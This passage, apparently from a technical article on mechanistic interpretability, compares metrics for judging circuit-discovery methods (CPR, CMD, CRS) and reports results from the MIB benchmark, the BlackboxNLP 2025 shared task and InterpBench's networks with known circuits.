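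ACDC is closer to pruning, since it permanently removes the connections it rejects and checks that the output stays the same. It could in principle keep components that became important only because of earlier removals. There may also be no single correct circuit for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

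### When a circuit does better than the network

If we remove only *h*<sub>3</sub> from the worked network, the remaining circuit overshoots. The score rises from 3.5 to 5, so faithfulness is 5 / 3.5 = 1.43. Faithfulness above 1 is good when the aim is to find neurons that support the answer, but a circuit meant to reproduce what the network does should stay close to 1.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that researchers were using the word "faithfulness" for both aims, so they split it into two measures. Each covers circuits of many sizes, where *k* is the share of the network's connections that the circuit *C*<sub>*k*</sub> keeps:

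$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is faithfulness's average distance from 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues estimate both by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% and joining the points with straight lines.

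The last layer of the example network shows how the two measures differ. Its neurons contribute +4, +1 and −1.5 to the score. We can add them to the circuit starting with the most helpful, or starting with the one that has the largest effect, regardless of sign.

| Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2 and 3 neurons | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful first: *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub> | 1.14, 1.43, 1 | 1.02 | 0.36 |
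| Largest first: *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> | 1.14, 0.71, 1 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

CPR favours the first order because it leaves the distracting neuron until last. CMD favours the second.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding strong hindering components. Researchers build the circuits for CMD by adding components in order of absolute score, so a strong hindering component enters early and lowers faithfulness. The method that found it then gets a worse CMD than one that missed it.

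A method that scores every neuron correctly can get a higher (worse) CMD than one that misses a hindering neuron. Suppose three neurons contribute −4, +3 and +3, for a total of 2. A method that scores all three correctly adds the hindering neuron first, so faithfulness goes from −2 to −0.5 to 1, and CMD is 1.67. A method that wrongly scores the hindering neuron near zero adds it last, so faithfulness goes from 1.5 to 3 to 1, and CMD is 1.00.

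Mueller and colleagues keep both measures because CPR suits someone who wants to know what promotes a behaviour, while CMD suits someone who wants the full algorithm, including parts that work against the answer. Knowing the full algorithm matters most when the behaviour is unwanted. We think they are right that a circuit without its hindering parts can't be a full explanation. But we also agree with the objection that the distance from 1 is a poor test of whether a method found those parts. A better test would compare each component's predicted sign with its measured sign.

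*Query Circuits* (2025) also notes that CMD treats a circuit that does too well the same as one that does too badly. It proposes a version that clips the distance to limit how much one very bad circuit can count.

Another weakness affects both measures. Since they weight all sizes equally, the stretch from 20% to 100% of the network makes up four fifths of the score, and MIB measures only three sizes there. A circuit of that size is no longer much of an explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose the circuit recognition score, or CRS, which spaces the sizes logarithmically and ignores overshoot:

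$$\mathrm{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *h* stands for faithfulness, kill or net; *ℓ*<sub>*j*</sub> is a circuit size; and *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the distance between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale.

The choice of metric can change which ranking of components comes out ahead. In a test on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour with the smallest circuits. A second recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the components, then overshot the full model's performance. The second ranking scored higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and slightly better on CMD, but the first scored higher on CRS (0.76 to 0.59).

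### Scores on the benchmark

MIB tests circuits in four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The tasks are the sentences with two names, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt for the ablations. As a control, the researchers scored random circuits, whose CMD was between 0.68 and 0.75.

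Most methods did far better than that. Attribution patching with gradients averaged between the two inputs did best overall, with a CMD of 0.04 or less on the two-name task in every model. Patching each connection exactly was not always better than estimating its effect. Exact patching had the best CMD in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the averaged gradients reached 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it is so slow. They add that even the exact effects of single connections may poorly predict the effect of removing many at once.

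Circuits made of whole components also did badly. MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so including one uses up much of the connection limit. The same rule would penalize a traced graph that included all of each neuron's connections when only some lead to targets.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several methods into an ensemble. Nikankin and colleagues filtered out connections with unstable signs, as described earlier, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful connections. A third team ablated entire paths from input to output. The table gives results for the two-name task.

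| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Ensemble of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Ablating whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The ensemble had the strongest CPR scores, while the method of Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure. The gains in CMD were tiny because the baseline was already close to zero on this task. The baseline left more room for improvement on the multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, but the method of Nikankin and colleagues did worse there, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14 for the baseline.

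Ablating whole paths corresponds most closely to the path contributions described earlier. It worked well in GPT-2 small but badly in Qwen-2.5, so one success on GPT-2 small, the field's most studied model, is weak evidence of how well a method will work on other models.

A method can have a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 because the two scores describe different circuits. The ranking for CPR keeps each connection's sign and leaves out hindering connections as long as possible, while the ranking for CMD uses absolute size. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits had, on average, more than twice the full model's margin. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats such gains as a sign of unfaithfulness, and by that standard these circuits do not explain the model's own decision.

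Edin and colleagues raised CPR further by correcting for a form of self-repair inside attention. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among earlier tokens. If it gives half to each of two tokens that carry the same information, removing one shifts all the attention to the other, and the output stays the same. For the same reason, gradients fail to reflect either token's contribution. The researchers spread the attention more evenly during the backward pass so that the effects no longer cancel.

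Edin and colleagues also hold the normalization fixed and halve the gradient at multiplications, as RelP does. Their method had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the averaged gradients, but about the same CMD. They suggest that it is better at separating helpful connections from hindering ones, a distinction that only CPR takes into account. Arora and colleagues report that RelP ranked first on CMD in three of five tasks in Llama-3.1 and second in the other two.

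*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns its ranking through training. In the newest comparison, which covered twelve combinations of model and task from MIB, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this method had a higher CPR than their own, mostly because its circuits overshot. Its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for theirs. The random circuits in the original benchmark had a CMD of about 0.7, but they consisted of connections, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

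Each method did best on the test that resembled its training. During training, Matryoshka attribution ablates everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate the circuit itself, as the kill test does. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the method's training resembled the test.

They also ranked attention heads by signed effect and by absolute effect, and compared the two rankings across three models and five tasks. Each cell in the table gives the CRS for the signed ranking first, then for the absolute ranking.

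| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.31 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.20 |

Keeping the sign improved every score, which supports Ahmad and colleagues' decision to separate necessary neurons from distracting ones. But part of the improvement follows from how the tests work. Removing only helpful heads lowers the margin most, and CRS does not penalize a circuit that does too well without its hindering heads.

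Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method scored 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48 with one fixed setting per model, barely above exact patching with the sign. Its advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97 minutes.

### Networks whose mechanism is known

All of these tests judge a circuit by its behaviour, because nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, provides networks whose circuits are known. The researchers write the mechanism as a small program and assign each step to particular parts of a transformer. They then train the transformer to change its answer as the program predicts when an assigned part's activations are swapped between inputs, and to keep its answer the same when any other part's activations are swapped.

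Mueller and colleagues trained a model in this way for the two-name task. They knew which connections belonged to the circuit, so they could score a ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The table lists these scores beside the CMD of the same methods on the same task in GPT-2 small.

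| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Averaged gradients between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Averaged gradients between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

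Some methods rank very differently in the two columns. Exact patching was among the best methods by CMD and the worst at finding the known circuit. Average ablation scored poorly by CMD but came second on the known circuit. Information flow routes, a method that only compares what one component writes with what the next one reads, did as well on the known circuit as one of the gradient methods.

The columns cover different models, so their disagreement doesn't prove that CMD is misleading. Part of the disagreement probably arises because MIB measures CMD with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found with the same kind of ablation. Still, the table gives reason not to treat a low CMD as proof that a method has found the right connections.

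The score of 0.28 for exact patching is puzzling because it is well below chance. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.72. One possible cause is that the ranking used signed effects, which would place connections that belong to the circuit but hinder the answer last. Mueller and colleagues suggest too few examples and interactions between connections, which could also contribute.

Later benchmarks build on the same design. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight pairs of models and tasks to InterpBench. It uses the known circuits to train a second network to find circuits in models outside its training data. The paper describes its results as preliminary and does not claim that its method is the strongest. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what each component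 of a known circuit does.

Mueller and colleagues point out that the tasks in InterpBench are fairly simple because people designed the known circuits by hand. Training also makes everything outside the circuit inert, so the models lack the backup components that hide the effects of single ablations in ordinary models. A method could therefore do well on InterpBench and still fail on GPT-2.

These networks are also transformers, so results on them don't show how well the connection-cut trace works on image classifiers. We know everything about the worked network, so it can show on a small scale what a test on image classifiers might reveal. On the first image, every neuron the trace marks as necessary helps the score, but the trace leaves out *g*<sub>3</sub>, one of the four hidden neurons that help.

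To test a tracing method, researchers could train a digit classifier with a planted distractor and a planted neuron that suppresses the distractor. They would know the sign of both effects in advance and could count how often a trace identifies each sign correctly.
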